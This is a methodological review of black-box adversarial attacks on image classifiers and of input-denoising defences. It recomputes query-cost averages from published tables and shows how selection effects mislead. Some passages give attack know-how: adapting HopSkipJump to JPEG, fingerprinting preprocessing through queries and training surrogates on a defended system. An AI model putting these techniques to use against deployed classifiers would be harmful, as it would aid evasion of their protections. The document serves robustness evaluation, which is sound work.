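They compared TREMBA with six other attacks. NES searched over all the colour values, and the two Trans-NES attacks did the same from an image prepared on the surrogate with PGD or FGSM. AutoZOOM searched in a compressed space like TREMBA's, but its generator had only learned to reproduce images, not to fool a network. The last two were P-RGF and Trans-P-RGF. The published averages, after the adjustment, were:

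| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 queries | ImageNet success | ImageNet queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 32.17% | 24,521 | 29.72% | 26,526 |
| Trans-NES (PGD) | 32.92% | 20,735 | 32.84% | 20,446 |
| Trans-NES (FGSM) | 33.17% | 20,873 | 33.66% | 18,547 |
| AutoZOOM | 33.70% | 14,870 | 38.75% | 14,605 |
| P-RGF | 22.37% | 25,818 | 32.51% | 17,926 |
| Trans-P-RGF | 20.88% | 27,222 | 31.03% | 19,262 |
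| TREMBA | 42.73% | 2,528 | 49.59% | 5,985 |
| TREMBA-OSP | 41.56% | 4,994 | 50.41% | 4,771 |

Huang and Zhang conclude that TREMBA raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points and cut queries by more than 50% on ImageNet and by 80% on CIFAR-10. Of these results, only the query reductions depend on how they averaged the query counts.

### The same results under four averages

The adjustment can be undone with simple arithmetic. Each of the eight ImageNet success rates matches a whole number of successes out of 609 images, presumably the images that the target classified correctly out of the 1,000 set aside for testing. On that basis, NES succeeded on 181 images, TREMBA on 302, and TREMBA-OSP, the best attack in the column, on 307.

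For NES, the published average of 26,526 queries over 307 attacks gives a total of 8,143,482. NES had 126 fewer successes than TREMBA-OSP, and the adjustment added 50,000 queries for each, or 6,300,000 in total. Subtracting these leaves 1,843,482 queries for 181 successful attacks, an average of 10,185. Counting 50,000 queries for each of the 428 failures brings the total to 23,243,482. The capped average over all 609 attacks is therefore 38,167 queries, and the average per success is about 128,400.

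The last three columns below are calculations of this kind from the published table, not figures that Huang and Zhang report.

| Attack | Images broken, of 609 | Success-only average | Capped average | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 181 | 10,185 | 38,167 | 128,400 |
| Trans-NES (PGD) | 200 | 4,635 | 35,102 | 106,900 |
| Trans-NES (FGSM) | 205 | 2,897 | 34,144 | 101,400 |
| AutoZOOM | 236 | 3,957 | 32,157 | 83,000 |
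| P-RGF | 198 | 269 | 33,831 | 104,100 |
| Trans-P-RGF | 189 | 71 | 34,505 | 111,200 |
| TREMBA | 302 | 5,256 | 27,812 | 56,100 |
| TREMBA-OSP | 307 | 4,771 | 27,200 | 54,000 |

The ratio of NES's queries to TREMBA's in this experiment depends on the measure. It is 1.4 by the capped average, 1.9 by the success-only average, 2.3 by queries per success and 4.4 by the published adjusted average.

The difference is even clearer in the comparison with AutoZOOM, the strongest of the earlier attacks. TREMBA needed 59% fewer queries than AutoZOOM by the adjusted average, 14% fewer by the capped average, and 33% more by the success-only average. The claimed reduction of more than 50% therefore depends on the adjustment.

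The success-only averages of P-RGF and Trans-P-RGF are very low because these attacks succeeded quickly or not at all. Trans-P-RGF's 189 successes took about 13,400 queries in total, roughly a quarter of the number it used on one failed attack. Ranking the attacks by success-only average would put Trans-P-RGF first, although only NES succeeded on fewer images.

With 609 images, the 95% margin of error is about 4.0 points for TREMBA's success rate and 3.6 points for NES's. The gap of almost 20 points between them is much too large to be due to chance. The two TREMBA variants differ by only five images, which is not enough to rank them. An error of 4 points in the success rate can also shift the capped average by up to 2,000 queries, while the variants' capped averages differ by only 612.

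On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives success-only averages of about 16,200 for NES and 2,528 for TREMBA, and capped averages of about 39,100 and 29,700. NES needed 6.4 times as many queries as TREMBA by the success-only average and 1.3 times as many by the capped average. The published averages differ by a factor of 9.7.

Adding or removing an attack can also change the adjusted averages of the others, even if nobody repeats the existing experiments. Without TREMBA-OSP, TREMBA would be the best attack in the ImageNet column and its average would be 5,256 instead of 5,985. If someone added a new attack that broke 80% of the images, TREMBA's adjusted average would rise to about 22,300 and NES's to about 35,200, and the ratio of NES's average to TREMBA's would fall from 4.4 to 1.6. The success-only averages, the capped averages and the queries per success would stay the same.

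### The contrast with undefended networks

Huang and Zhang also attacked four undefended ImageNet networks, with the same perturbation limit and budget. TREMBA broke every image and averaged between 61 and 183 queries, depending on the network. NES broke at least 99.86% of images and averaged between 872 and 1,255 queries. When an attack breaks every image, its success-only average, capped average and number of queries per success are all equal.

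Against ResNeXt-101 DenoiseAll, TREMBA's average query count over successful attacks was almost 29 times its average on the hardest of these four networks, and the attack still failed on half of the images. The defended network was clearly much harder to attack, but besides its denoising blocks it had a different architecture and adversarial training, and the attacker used a different surrogate. TREMBA also failed on 57% of images against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had no denoising blocks, so adversarial training could account for much of the difference on ImageNet too.

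## Whether denoising makes an attack need more queries

To measure a denoiser's effect, a tester attacks the same images twice, once with the denoiser off and once with it on. The classifier's weights, the attack and its settings, the perturbation limit and the query budget stay the same. The test uses only images that the classifier labels correctly both with and without the denoiser. Tᵢ(off) and Tᵢ(on) are the query counts for image i in the two runs.

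If the attack breaks an image both with the denoiser on and with it off, Tᵢ(on)/Tᵢ(off) is the factor by which queries increase for that image. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (Aithal and Li, 2021) uses a ratio of this kind for a defence that adds noise to the classifier's scores. If the attack breaks the image only with the denoiser off, the tester knows only that the ratio is greater than Q/Tᵢ(off). Most attacks make random choices, so the query count for an image varies between runs, and the tester needs to repeat the attack both with and without the denoiser.

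A tester can measure the effect of an input denoiser by switching it off, but measuring the effect of feature denoising requires an otherwise identical network trained without the filters. Huang and Zhang tested TREMBA on a network with denoising blocks, but not on a matching network without them.

### How the average can fall when every image gets harder

Suppose a denoiser triples the number of queries for every image, and the budget is 5,000. These figures are invented:

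| Image | Denoiser off | Denoiser on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 600 |
| 3 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 2,000 | fails (would need 6,000) |
| 5 | 4,000 | fails (would need 12,000) |
| Success-only average | 1,440 | 1,200 |
| Capped average | 1,440 | 2,720 |

The success-only average falls by 17%, although no image has become easier to attack. The fall is a selection effect. Images 4 and 5 needed the most queries without the defence, and the average excludes them once the defence makes the attacks on them fail.

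The capped average correctly rises, but by a factor of only 1.9, because it counts the two failures as 5,000 queries each when they would have taken 6,000 and 12,000. Only the three images the attack broke both times give the true factor of 3, averaging 400 queries with the denoiser off and 1,200 with it on.

A reader can often tell from published figures whether selection is a danger. The capped average C, the success rate s and the success-only average U satisfy

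Q − C = s × (Q − U).

If s falls and U rises, C must rise too, so the attack has become harder by either average. If s and U both fall, U alone doesn't show whether the attack has become harder.

### Ten attacks on the same thousand images

Yang and colleagues come close to a paired comparison. They ran ten query attacks on Inception-V3 with no defence, with JPEG compression and with the guided denoiser, always with an ℓ2 limit of 16.37 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Their supplement gives the capped averages:

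| Attack | Success: none | JPEG | Guided denoiser | Capped average: none | JPEG | Guided denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 88.2% | 14.9% | 57.6% | 2,703 | 8,857 | 5,838 |
| Bandits | 97.7% | 95.8% | 20.3% | 1,047 | 1,461 | 8,124 |
| RGF | 97.7% | 74.4% | 22.0% | 1,513 | 3,190 | 8,332 |
| P-RGF with coarse probes | 99.0% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 731 | 1,232 | 3,052 |
| Subspace | 96.6% | 46.7% | 93.2% | 1,920 | 6,298 | 2,189 |
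| SimBA | 97.8% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 1,075 | 1,132 | 1,152 |
| SimBA+ | 98.2% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 892 | 962 | 963 |
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.2% | 410 | 458 | 566 |
| SimBA++ | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 373 | 499 | 552 |
| LeBA | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 302 | 390 | 460 |

RGF (random gradient-free) estimates gradients from random noise, much as NES does. The Subspace attack takes its search directions from surrogate models. SimBA adds or subtracts one small pattern at a time and keeps the change if the loss improves.

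The capped average rose in all 20 comparisons with the undefended network, while the success-only average fell in six. The most extreme of these six is Bandits against the guided denoiser, where success dropped by 77.4 percentage points. With JPEG, RGF's success-only average fell from 1,314 to 847 queries, while its capped average more than doubled.

How much denoising increases the number of queries depends almost entirely on the attack. The guided denoiser multiplied the capped average number of queries by 7.8 for Bandits and by 1.07 for SimBA. The increase for SimBA is small but repeatable. Three runs without a defence gave capped averages between 1,066 and 1,090 queries, and three with the denoiser gave 1,149 to 1,156.

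The defences hardly changed Square Attack's success-only average, which was 352 queries with no defence, 342 with JPEG and 393 with the guided denoiser. Its capped average rose by 156 queries with the denoiser, but about 120 of those came from 12 more failures per thousand images.

### Whether it was the same classifier

These comparisons assume that each defence used the same classifier, which Yang and colleagues do not establish. They took the undefended networks from a public library of pretrained models. For the defences, they used the official code "together with the defensive model weights", and they state only that all the results are based on Inception-V3. Two networks can share that architecture and have different weights. Yang and colleagues also do not state whether each defended system labelled all the original images correctly.

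Their results for an adversarially trained Inception-V3 give a reason to take this seriously, because for several attacks they almost match the results for the guided denoiser. SimBA succeeded on 98.0% of images in both tests, with averages of 978 and 972 queries over successful attacks. Square Attack averaged 388 and 393 queries, and a pure transfer attack succeeded on 39.2% and 39.3% of images. The match may be a coincidence, but one would also expect it if the denoiser had been placed in front of the adversarially trained network.

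In that case the correct baseline would be the adversarially trained network without a denoiser. Bandits succeeded on 96.6% of images against that network, so the denoiser would still have stopped it almost completely. But the small increases for SimBA and Square Attack would have come from the adversarial training, and the denoiser would have made those attacks need almost no extra queries.

An earlier test used the same 1,000 images, limit and budget. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, introduced P-RGF and compared it with RGF and NES. They name Inception-V3 as the classifier behind their JPEG defence, but do not name the one behind the guided denoiser. Their RGF results agree with Yang and colleagues' on the undefended network and on nothing else:

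| RGF against | Cheng and colleagues: success | Success-only average | Yang and colleagues: success | Success-only average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.7% | 1,309 | 97.7% | 1,314 |
| JPEG | 41.5% | 3,126 | 74.4% | 847 |
| Guided denoiser | 50.3% | 3,569 | 22.0% | 2,419 |

With JPEG, the success-only average more than doubled in one paper and fell by a third in the other. The defence that stops RGF more often also differs between the two papers. The attack evidently started out the same in both, so the difference probably comes from how each group set up the defences (for example, the compression strength) or adjusted the attack for them. A single published figure for "RGF against JPEG" is therefore weak evidence about JPEG in general.

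Cheng and colleagues' results for P-RGF have a different problem, because the attack changed along with the defence. They smoothed the surrogate's gradient when attacking the defences, since this works better on defended models. RGF has no surrogate, so it provides the cleaner comparison.

### Why some attacks suffer more than others

The usual explanation is that the denoiser removes the tiny probes used to estimate gradients. Cheng and colleagues scaled RGF's probes to change a typical colour value by 0.0001 of its range, about a fortieth of one step on the 0–255 scale.

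An ordinary JPEG encoder takes colour values in whole levels, so they must be rounded first. If their fractional parts are spread evenly, rounding leaves about 98% of the values unchanged by such a probe and moves the other 2% by a full level. Compression then also rounds the strengths of the wave patterns that represent the image. The classifier may therefore receive a pattern that has little to do with the one the attacker sent, in which case the attacker attributes the change in scores to the wrong pattern.

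The signal is weak even without a denoiser. Aithal and Li measured how much the probability of a class other than the top one differed between the two sides of a mirrored pair. On an undefended Inception-V3, with a step of 0.00001, the average difference was 0.00000005. A small disturbance inside the system could mask a difference that small.

Square Attack and SimBA depend only on whether the loss fell. Square Attack also changes whole patches, and Yang and colleagues used a version of SimBA that spreads each change smoothly over neighbouring pixels. A filter that removes fine detail should let both kinds of change through, and the defences affected these two attacks least.

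Two results support parts of this explanation, and the first concerns the size of the perturbation. The transfer attack that Yang and colleagues tested sends one finished image and makes no probes. Its perturbation may be as large as the ℓ2 limit allows, which is about 8 levels per colour value if spread evenly, or roughly 300 times the size of an RGF probe. The attack succeeded on 49.0% of images with no defence and 48.2% with JPEG compression, so compression removed almost none of its effect. The guided denoiser reduced its success rate to 39.3%.

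Cheng and colleagues also tested the probe's shape by running RGF in two versions. The standard version draws separate noise for each pixel. The coarse version draws noise on a 50 by 50 grid and enlarges it to the full image, so each random value covers a block about six pixels wide. The probe has the same overall length in both versions.

| Defence | RGF, fine probes | RGF, coarse probes |
|---|---|---|
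| None | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| JPEG | 41.5% | 70.4% |
| Guided denoiser | 50.3% | 83.7% |

Coarse probes added 1.4 points to the success rate without a defence and 33.4 points with the guided denoiser. This is expected if the denoiser removes fine noise but leaves coarse blocks. However, a coarse grid also reduces the search from 268,203 dimensions to 7,500, which makes any gradient easier to estimate. Even on the undefended network, it cut the average number of queries by 30%. The success rate there was already close to 100%, so it could not rise much. Coarse probes therefore work better against these defences, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from surviving the denoising and how much from the easier search.

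Some results do not fit the explanation. NES and RGF both send fine random noise, and in Cheng and colleagues' tests they performed about equally well against each defence. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, JPEG nearly stopped NES but left RGF with a 74.4% success rate, while the guided denoiser left NES with 57.6% and RGF with 22.0%. The loss of small probes might explain why both attacks became less successful, but not why JPEG hindered NES more and the guided denoiser hindered RGF more. Differences in the attacks' settings seem a more likely cause.

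A direct test would send the same probes through the system with the denoiser off and on, compare the differences in the scores, and then repeat the comparison with larger probes. None of these papers reports this test, so the claim that denoisers erase small probes is still an inference from success rates.

### ComDefend and Feature Distillation

Ma, Chen and Yong (2020), in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, tested two other input denoisers. ComDefend is a neural network that compresses and restores the image, and Feature Distillation is a version of JPEG redesigned for classifiers. Their Simulator Attack trains a surrogate on recordings of earlier attacks on many networks. It then queries the target in only one of every five steps and uses the surrogate for the rest.

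The CIFAR-10 tests had an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The medians below cover successful attacks only.

| Attack | Four undefended networks | ComDefend | Feature Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 71.4–86.8%, median 300–600 | 60.4%, median 400 | 54.5%, median 450 |
| Bandits | 99.4–100%, median 166–560 | 44.7%, median 100 | 55.2%, median 114 |
| Simulator Attack | 96.5–99.9%, median 83–469 | 54.9%, median 46 | 60.8%, median 50 |

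Bandits and the Simulator Attack had lower median query counts against both denoisers than against any undefended network, although they failed on about half of the images. Counting only successful attacks produces this pattern. The Simulator Attack's median against ComDefend was 46 queries, which means that it broke about 27% of all the images within 46 queries. The medians for RGF and P-RGF rose, so leaving out failed attacks does not always result in a lower median.

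These comparisons are not paired, because Ma and colleagues placed both denoisers in front of a ResNet-50 but used other networks as the undefended targets, according to the supplement to their paper. Results on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, show how comparing across networks can mislead. NES succeeded on 69.5% of images against ComDefend, but on 45.3% and 45.5% against two undefended ResNeXt-101 networks. Taken at face value, those figures would mean that the denoiser made the classifier easier to attack.

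The closest thing to a baseline is another ResNet-50 with no denoiser or adversarial training, which Ma and colleagues trained with a loss that pushes the classes' features apart. On CIFAR-10, Bandits succeeded on 84.0% of images against it, 39 percentage points more than against ComDefend. For NES the gap was less than 5 points. ComDefend therefore probably obstructed Bandits, but the other model's special loss may also have affected these results.

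Ma and colleagues conclude that the Simulator Attack performs best against ComDefend. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 433 queries per successful attack, compared with 1,130 for NES, but NES succeeded on more images. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the averages are nearly equal, at about 4,750 for the Simulator Attack and 4,640 for NES.

### Training-time and inference-time defences

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares defences built in during training with defences added at inference. Input denoisers usually belong to the second group, but the benchmark does not include one. Its inference-time defences are RND, which adds random noise to each input, and AAA, which alters the returned scores, and its training-time defence is adversarial training. It uses targeted attacks on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 and a budget of 100,000 queries.

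Zheng and colleagues found that RND mainly raised the number of queries, while attacks succeeded about as often as before or slightly less often. Adversarial training lowered the success rate considerably, but the number of queries stayed close to that for an undefended ResNet-50. AAA also lowered the success rate, and the attacks that succeeded needed relatively few queries. They describe RND as a trade-off between performance and the number of queries, and adversarial training as a different kind of resistance.

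The finding for RND is more secure. If an attack breaks almost the same share of images but its average query count rises, selection can explain little of the rise. The finding for adversarial training is harder to interpret because the benchmark averages queries over successful attacks only. If an attack averages 20,000 queries per success against both networks but its success rate falls from 90% to 50%, an average that counts each failure as 100,000 queries rises from 28,000 to 60,000. The success-only average can therefore stay the same even if the queries needed per image increase greatly. The two networks are also tested on different images, since the benchmark attacks only images that each network labels correctly, and adversarial training lowered that share from 76% to 55% in one case and 43% in another.

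Elsewhere in the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues compare network architectures by dividing the success-only average by the success rate. This ratio penalises failures, but not always enough. For Bandits against the guided denoiser in Yang and colleagues' test, it would correctly rise, from 856 to 3,742. For RGF against JPEG, it would fall from 1,344 to 1,138, although RGF failed on ten times as many images. The ratio does not include the query budget, so a failure after 10,000 queries raises it no more than a failure after 1,000.

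In the benchmark, as in the other tests, a defence's effect varied with the attack. Two decision-based attacks that use random search, SFA and RayS, succeeded on more than 70% of images against every defence tested. OPT and Sign-OPT, which estimate gradients from labels, often succeeded on none. These results don't show that denoisers behave like RND just because both work at inference time. In Yang and colleagues' test, the guided denoiser left SimBA's success rate intact but reduced Bandits' to nearly zero, so one denoiser can look like either type of defence.

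### What a higher query cost can mean

Saying that a defence makes an attack need more queries is most accurate when the attack still breaks nearly all the same images but uses more queries on each. The success curve then shifts to the right and ends at about the same height. LeBA's results against the guided denoiser seem to fit this pattern, since its success rate fell by only 0.6 points while its average query count over successful attacks rose from 244 to 344.

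The same denoiser mostly stopped Bandits rather than slowing it down. Successful attacks averaged 760 queries, so at most 15% of them can have taken 5,000 or more. The second half of the budget therefore added at most about 3 percentage points to the success rate, and there is little reason to think that another 10,000 queries would have helped much. The capped average of 8,124 queries is thus not good evidence that a patient attacker would succeed with eight times as many queries.

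An image that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to another. Behind the guided denoiser, Bandits failed on 797 of every 1,000 images, but Square Attack failed on only 18, so almost every image had an adversarial example within the same perturbation limit. Square Attack found one in fewer than 10,000 queries for at least 779 of the 797 images on which Bandits failed.

An attacker can also switch attacks when a defence appears, so the useful comparison for a defender is between the attack that needs the fewest queries without the denoiser and the one that needs the fewest with it, even if they are different attacks. In Yang and colleagues' results, LeBA needed the fewest each time, and its capped average rose from 302 queries without a defence to 390 with JPEG and 460 with the guided denoiser. For an attacker without a surrogate, Square Attack needed the fewest, and its average rose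 from 410 to 458 with JPEG and 566 with the guided denoiser. If the classifier was the same throughout, the best available attack needed about one and a half times as many queries against the guided denoiser, though an attack designed with the denoiser in mind might need fewer.

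## What the attacker knows about the denoiser, and costs the query count leaves out

In Yang and colleagues' tests, LeBA needed fewer queries than Square Attack, but only LeBA's attacker had a surrogate model. Comparing query counts shows which attack searches more efficiently only if both attackers had the same knowledge and resources.

### Attacking without knowing about the processing step

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much it helps an attacker to know what happens to the image before classification. They put one processing step in front of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then ran decision-based attacks on 1,000 images with 5,000 queries each. Their measure is the average ℓ2 distance between the original image and the adversarial one, so a smaller number means a stronger attack.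 These are the results for untargeted HopSkipJump:

| Step before the classifier | Attack ignores the step | Attack uses the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking, 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| The same, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| The same, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding colours to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

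The paper's main claim is that one ordinary step makes attacks up to seven times less effective. The factor of seven is a ratio of distances after a fixed number of queries, such as 25.5 to 3.6, and does not mean that the attack needs seven times as many queries.

The loss arises because many changes to the input never reach the classifier. Nearest-neighbour shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels keeps about one pixel in 21. If an attacker spreads a change evenly over the large image, the part that falls on the kept pixels has only 1/√21, or about 1/4.6, of the total ℓ2 length. The whole change must therefore be 4.6 times as long to have the same effect as it would without the resizing. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.6 gives about 16.5, the distance that Sitawarin and colleagues measured.

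This attacker could therefore recover almost all of the loss without another query by restoring the discarded pixels to their original values. The search had already found a good adversarial image, but the attacker did not know which parts of the change were useless.

Bilinear shrinking forces even an attacker who knows about it to make a larger change to the image. Each pixel of the small image is a weighted average of four pixels in the large one. With equal weights, raising that average by one level means raising all four pixels by one level, a change with an ℓ2 length of 2, compared with 1 for a single pixel. This may explain much of the difference between 6.0 and 3.6.

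### How an attack uses the step

Sitawarin and colleagues bypass cropping and shrinking. The attacker first shrinks the image and runs an ordinary attack on the small version, which passes through the service unchanged. The attacker then calculates the smallest change to the large original that produces the same small adversarial image.

Colour rounding and JPEG need a different method, an adapted version of HopSkipJump, because the attacker can't search freely among their outputs. The standard HopSkipJump estimates a gradient by adding random noise to the image and checking the labels.

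1. The attacker passes each noisy copy through a local copy of the processing step before sending it.
2. The attacker estimates the gradient from the changes that survived processing, not from the original noise.
3. A differentiable version of the step converts this gradient into a direction for the unprocessed image.
4. After the search, the attacker looks for a smaller change to the original that still gives a wrong label.

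The second step addresses the problem suspected in tests of denoisers, where the attacker attributes a change in the output to a noise pattern that the classifier never received. An attacker with a copy of the denoiser knows which pattern reaches the classifier.

With JPEG compression, the adapted attack reached a distance of 1.5, compared with 3.6 for HopSkipJump without compression. The comparison somewhat favours the adapted attack, because only it had a final stage that searched for a smaller change. Even so, the figures provide no evidence that compression protected the classifier against an informed attacker.

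Sitawarin and colleagues also tested SwinIR, a neural network trained to remove noise from photographs. HopSkipJump reached an average distance of 24.4 when it ignored the denoiser, and the adapted attack reached 10.5. Knowledge of the denoiser cut the distance by more than half, but how much protection remained is unclear, because the test used smaller images and had no run without the denoiser. Another attack, designed for resizing and adapted to SwinIR, reached only 55.0, far worse than HopSkipJump did when it ignored the denoiser, so adapting an attack to the denoiser does not always help.

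Sitawarin and colleagues ran QEBA, another decision-based attack, with budgets from 500 to 50,000 queries. Distances levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and extra queries never made up for ignoring the preprocessing step. With nearest-neighbour shrinking, the informed attack's distance was smaller by a factor of about 4.5 to 4.8 at every budget. With JPEG, the factor was 1.1 at 500 queries and 2.5 beyond 10,000, so a test that stopped at 500 queries would have shown almost no benefit from knowing about the compression.

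They conclude that handling the processing step correctly matters more than choosing a stronger attack, and that even their weakest informed attack beats every uninformed one. The second claim holds when images are shrunk from 1,024 pixels but not when they are cropped, where Sign-OPT reached 5.8 with knowledge of the step and HopSkipJump reached 4.2 without it.

### Identifying the step through queries

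An attacker who does not know the processing step can try to identify it. Sitawarin and colleagues start by finding two images that differ by one level in a single colour value but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Both images are so close to the classifier's boundary that almost any further change is likely to give them the same label.

The attacker then guesses a step and makes changes that this step would erase. If the guess is a crop to 224 pixels, for example, the attacker alters only the border outside that crop. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same two inputs as before and returns the same two labels. If it is wrong, some of the changes get through, and at least one label will probably change. The attacker repeats the test until a wrong guess is unlikely to have passed every time.

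Sitawarin and colleagues tried to identify the preprocessing steps used by publicly hosted ImageNet models, testing ten models for each kind of step. They needed an average of 52 queries to identify a crop, 70 for a JPEG quality setting and 49 for a resizing method from a short list of common ones. Identifying a resizing method with any output size from 200 to 800 pixels took an average of 632 queries, with a standard deviation of 543.

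These queries belong in the attack's cost. If identifying the step takes K queries and the attacker then attacks N images with an average of C queries each, the full cost per image is

C + K/N.

An extra 632 queries add 13% to a 5,000-query search on one image. They would more than double the query count of an attack that averages 400 queries. Spread over 1,000 images, they add less than one query per image.

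The method is less suited to trained denoisers, because the attacker needs a list of possible steps and a local copy of each one. Getting a copy is easy for JPEG and feasible for a denoiser with published weights, but a company's private denoiser would not be on the list. The test also assumes that an image always gets the same label, which may not hold if the defence adds randomness.

### Training a surrogate on the defended system's answers

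An attacker can also adapt to a denoiser without identifying it, by training a surrogate to imitate the whole defended system. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tests nine defences this way, including Feature Distillation and ComDefend. The attacker takes some of the target's training images and replaces their correct labels with those the defended system assigns. The attacker then trains a surrogate on these labels, uses it to create slightly altered images, and has the system label those too. After four rounds, the attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and sends the resulting adversarial images to the target.

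The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked with the momentum iterative method, a gradient attack. The figures for the two denoisers come from adding the paper's published differences to the undefended network's accuracy.

| Share of training images the attacker has | No defence | Feature Distillation | ComDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 75.7% | 90.2% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 45.1% | 67.5% |
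| 50% | 42.6% | 41.6% | 35.9% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 32.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 39.7% | 34.3% |

Feature Distillation was no better than having no defence, or clearly worse, except against the attacker with all the training images, where it gained 13.8 points. Even that gain is partly due to which images the test counted. Feature Distillation labels only about 71% of unaltered images correctly, yet it kept 96.6% accuracy under a weaker attack, so the test must have used only images that the defended system labelled correctly before the attack.

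Multiplying the share of attacks that fail by clean accuracy gives robust accuracy. Against the attacker with all the training images, robust accuracy is 28.3% with Feature Distillation and 24.0% without it, so the gain shrinks to 4.3 points. Against the other four attackers, robust accuracy was lower with Feature Distillation than with no defence.

In Ma and colleagues' tests, both denoisers cut Bandits' success rate on CIFAR-10 to about half its rate on undefended networks. The two studies used different classifiers and settings, so the figures are not directly comparable. But Bandits depends on small probes surviving the denoiser, while Mahmood and colleagues' attacker sends complete adversarial images, which may explain why the denoisers hindered Bandits more.

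The amount of training data the attacker had affected the success rate more than either denoiser did. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 20.7% of images when the attacker had 1% of the training set and on 74.1% when the attacker had all of it. Two attacks that each send a single finished image can therefore have very different success rates because one attacker had more data, even though their query counts are the same.

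The count of one query per image also excludes the queries used to train the surrogate. Mahmood and colleagues start with up to 50,000 images and double the set between rounds. If the attacker keeps the labels from earlier rounds, the complete procedure needs about 400,000 queries, or 4,000 when starting with 1% of the images. For an attacker with 1,000 images to alter, 400,000 queries works out to 400 per image before any altered image is sent, which is close to Square Attack's average in several of Yang and colleagues' tests.

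### How closely the surrogate resembles the target

Attackers often use ready-made surrogates instead of training their own. Djilani and colleagues attacked ImageNet models at 4/255 with both ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates, and found that the choice of surrogate can decide the result. Two of their attacks that show this are GHOST, a transfer attack that randomly varies one surrogate, and BASES, which combines several surrogates and adjusts their weights using the target's outputs. Swin-L is among the strongest adversarially trained models on RobustBench.

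| Attack and target | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| GHOST on an undefended ResNet-50 | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| BASES on an undefended ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| GHOST on Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| BASES on Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |

BASES seems to lose almost all its strength against Swin-L when it uses ordinary surrogates. But with robust surrogates, its success rate falls only from 17.94% to 12.55%, mainly because they make the attack on the undefended network much weaker. A fair test lets the attacker choose the better surrogate for each target, which gives success rates of 81.08% against the undefended network and 12.55% against the defended one.

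On average across the attacks, robust surrogates lowered the success rate against the undefended network by about 35 percentage points and raised it against robust targets by about six. Djilani and colleagues also compared the models' gradients on 1,000 images. The robust targets' gradients were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the networks had very different designs.

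A poor surrogate can also change which attack looks best. Against the undefended ResNet-50, TREMBA with ordinary surrogates succeeded on 89.56% of images and Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, on 79.04%. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, TREMBA's success rate was 3.56% and Square Attack's was about 16%. TREMBA's success rate was about 50% in Huang and Zhang's test against a denoising target, but their attacker had a surrogate with the same kind of denoising blocks, so the result may not apply to attackers who have only ordinary networks.

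One of Djilani and colleagues' results may be relevant to input denoisers, although none of their targets is a denoising defence. A defence that mixes an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one ranked second on RobustBench, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network made the defence vulnerable because it resembles the attackers' surrogates. Input denoisers often have an ordinary classifier behind them, so attacks that use ordinary surrogates may work well against them too. This would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that JPEG hardly reduced the success of a transfer attack.

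### Giving the older attack the same help

Researchers who introduce an attack that uses surrogates often compare it with older attacks that have none. Suya and colleagues repeated one such comparison. The newer attack, ODS-RGF, uses the gradients of four surrogates to choose its search directions. They gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way, by using them to prepare an adversarial image and starting a search only if that image failed.

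| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | Four | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as Square Attack run without surrogates, but more than ten times as many as Square Attack run with them. The original comparison therefore measured the value of having surrogates more than the quality of the new search. Counting ODS-RGF's failures would increase its disadvantage.

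The average of 117 queries also combines images that transferred, which took a single query each, with images that needed a search. If those searches took about as many queries as Square Attack usually does, only about 5% of the images needed one. A denoiser that blocked the search but not the transferred images would then leave this attack's success rate almost unchanged.

An attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less, since it can ignore the extra information, but this is not always true of published attacks. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to targeted attacks on a service that returns the top label and its score. SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better at most query budgets. Comparisons should therefore include attacks designed to work with less information.

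### Tuning one attack more than another

Most attacks have settings, such as a step size, and the best values can change when a denoiser is present. Sitawarin and colleagues tried five settings for each attack and reported the best. Tuning usually reduced the distance by a factor of about 1.5, but the effect was much larger for HopSkipJump on JPEG at quality 60:

| | Default setting | Best setting tried |
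|---|---|---|
| Attack ignores JPEG | 29.2 | 9.2 |
| Attack uses JPEG | 22.2 | 1.5 |

Knowing about the compression reduces the distance by a factor of 6 if the informed and uninformed attacks are both tuned, but by a factor of only 1.3 if neither is. Comparing a tuned informed attack with an untuned uninformed one would exaggerate the factor to 19, while comparing an untuned informed attack with a tuned uninformed one would make knowledge of the defence look harmful to the attacker.

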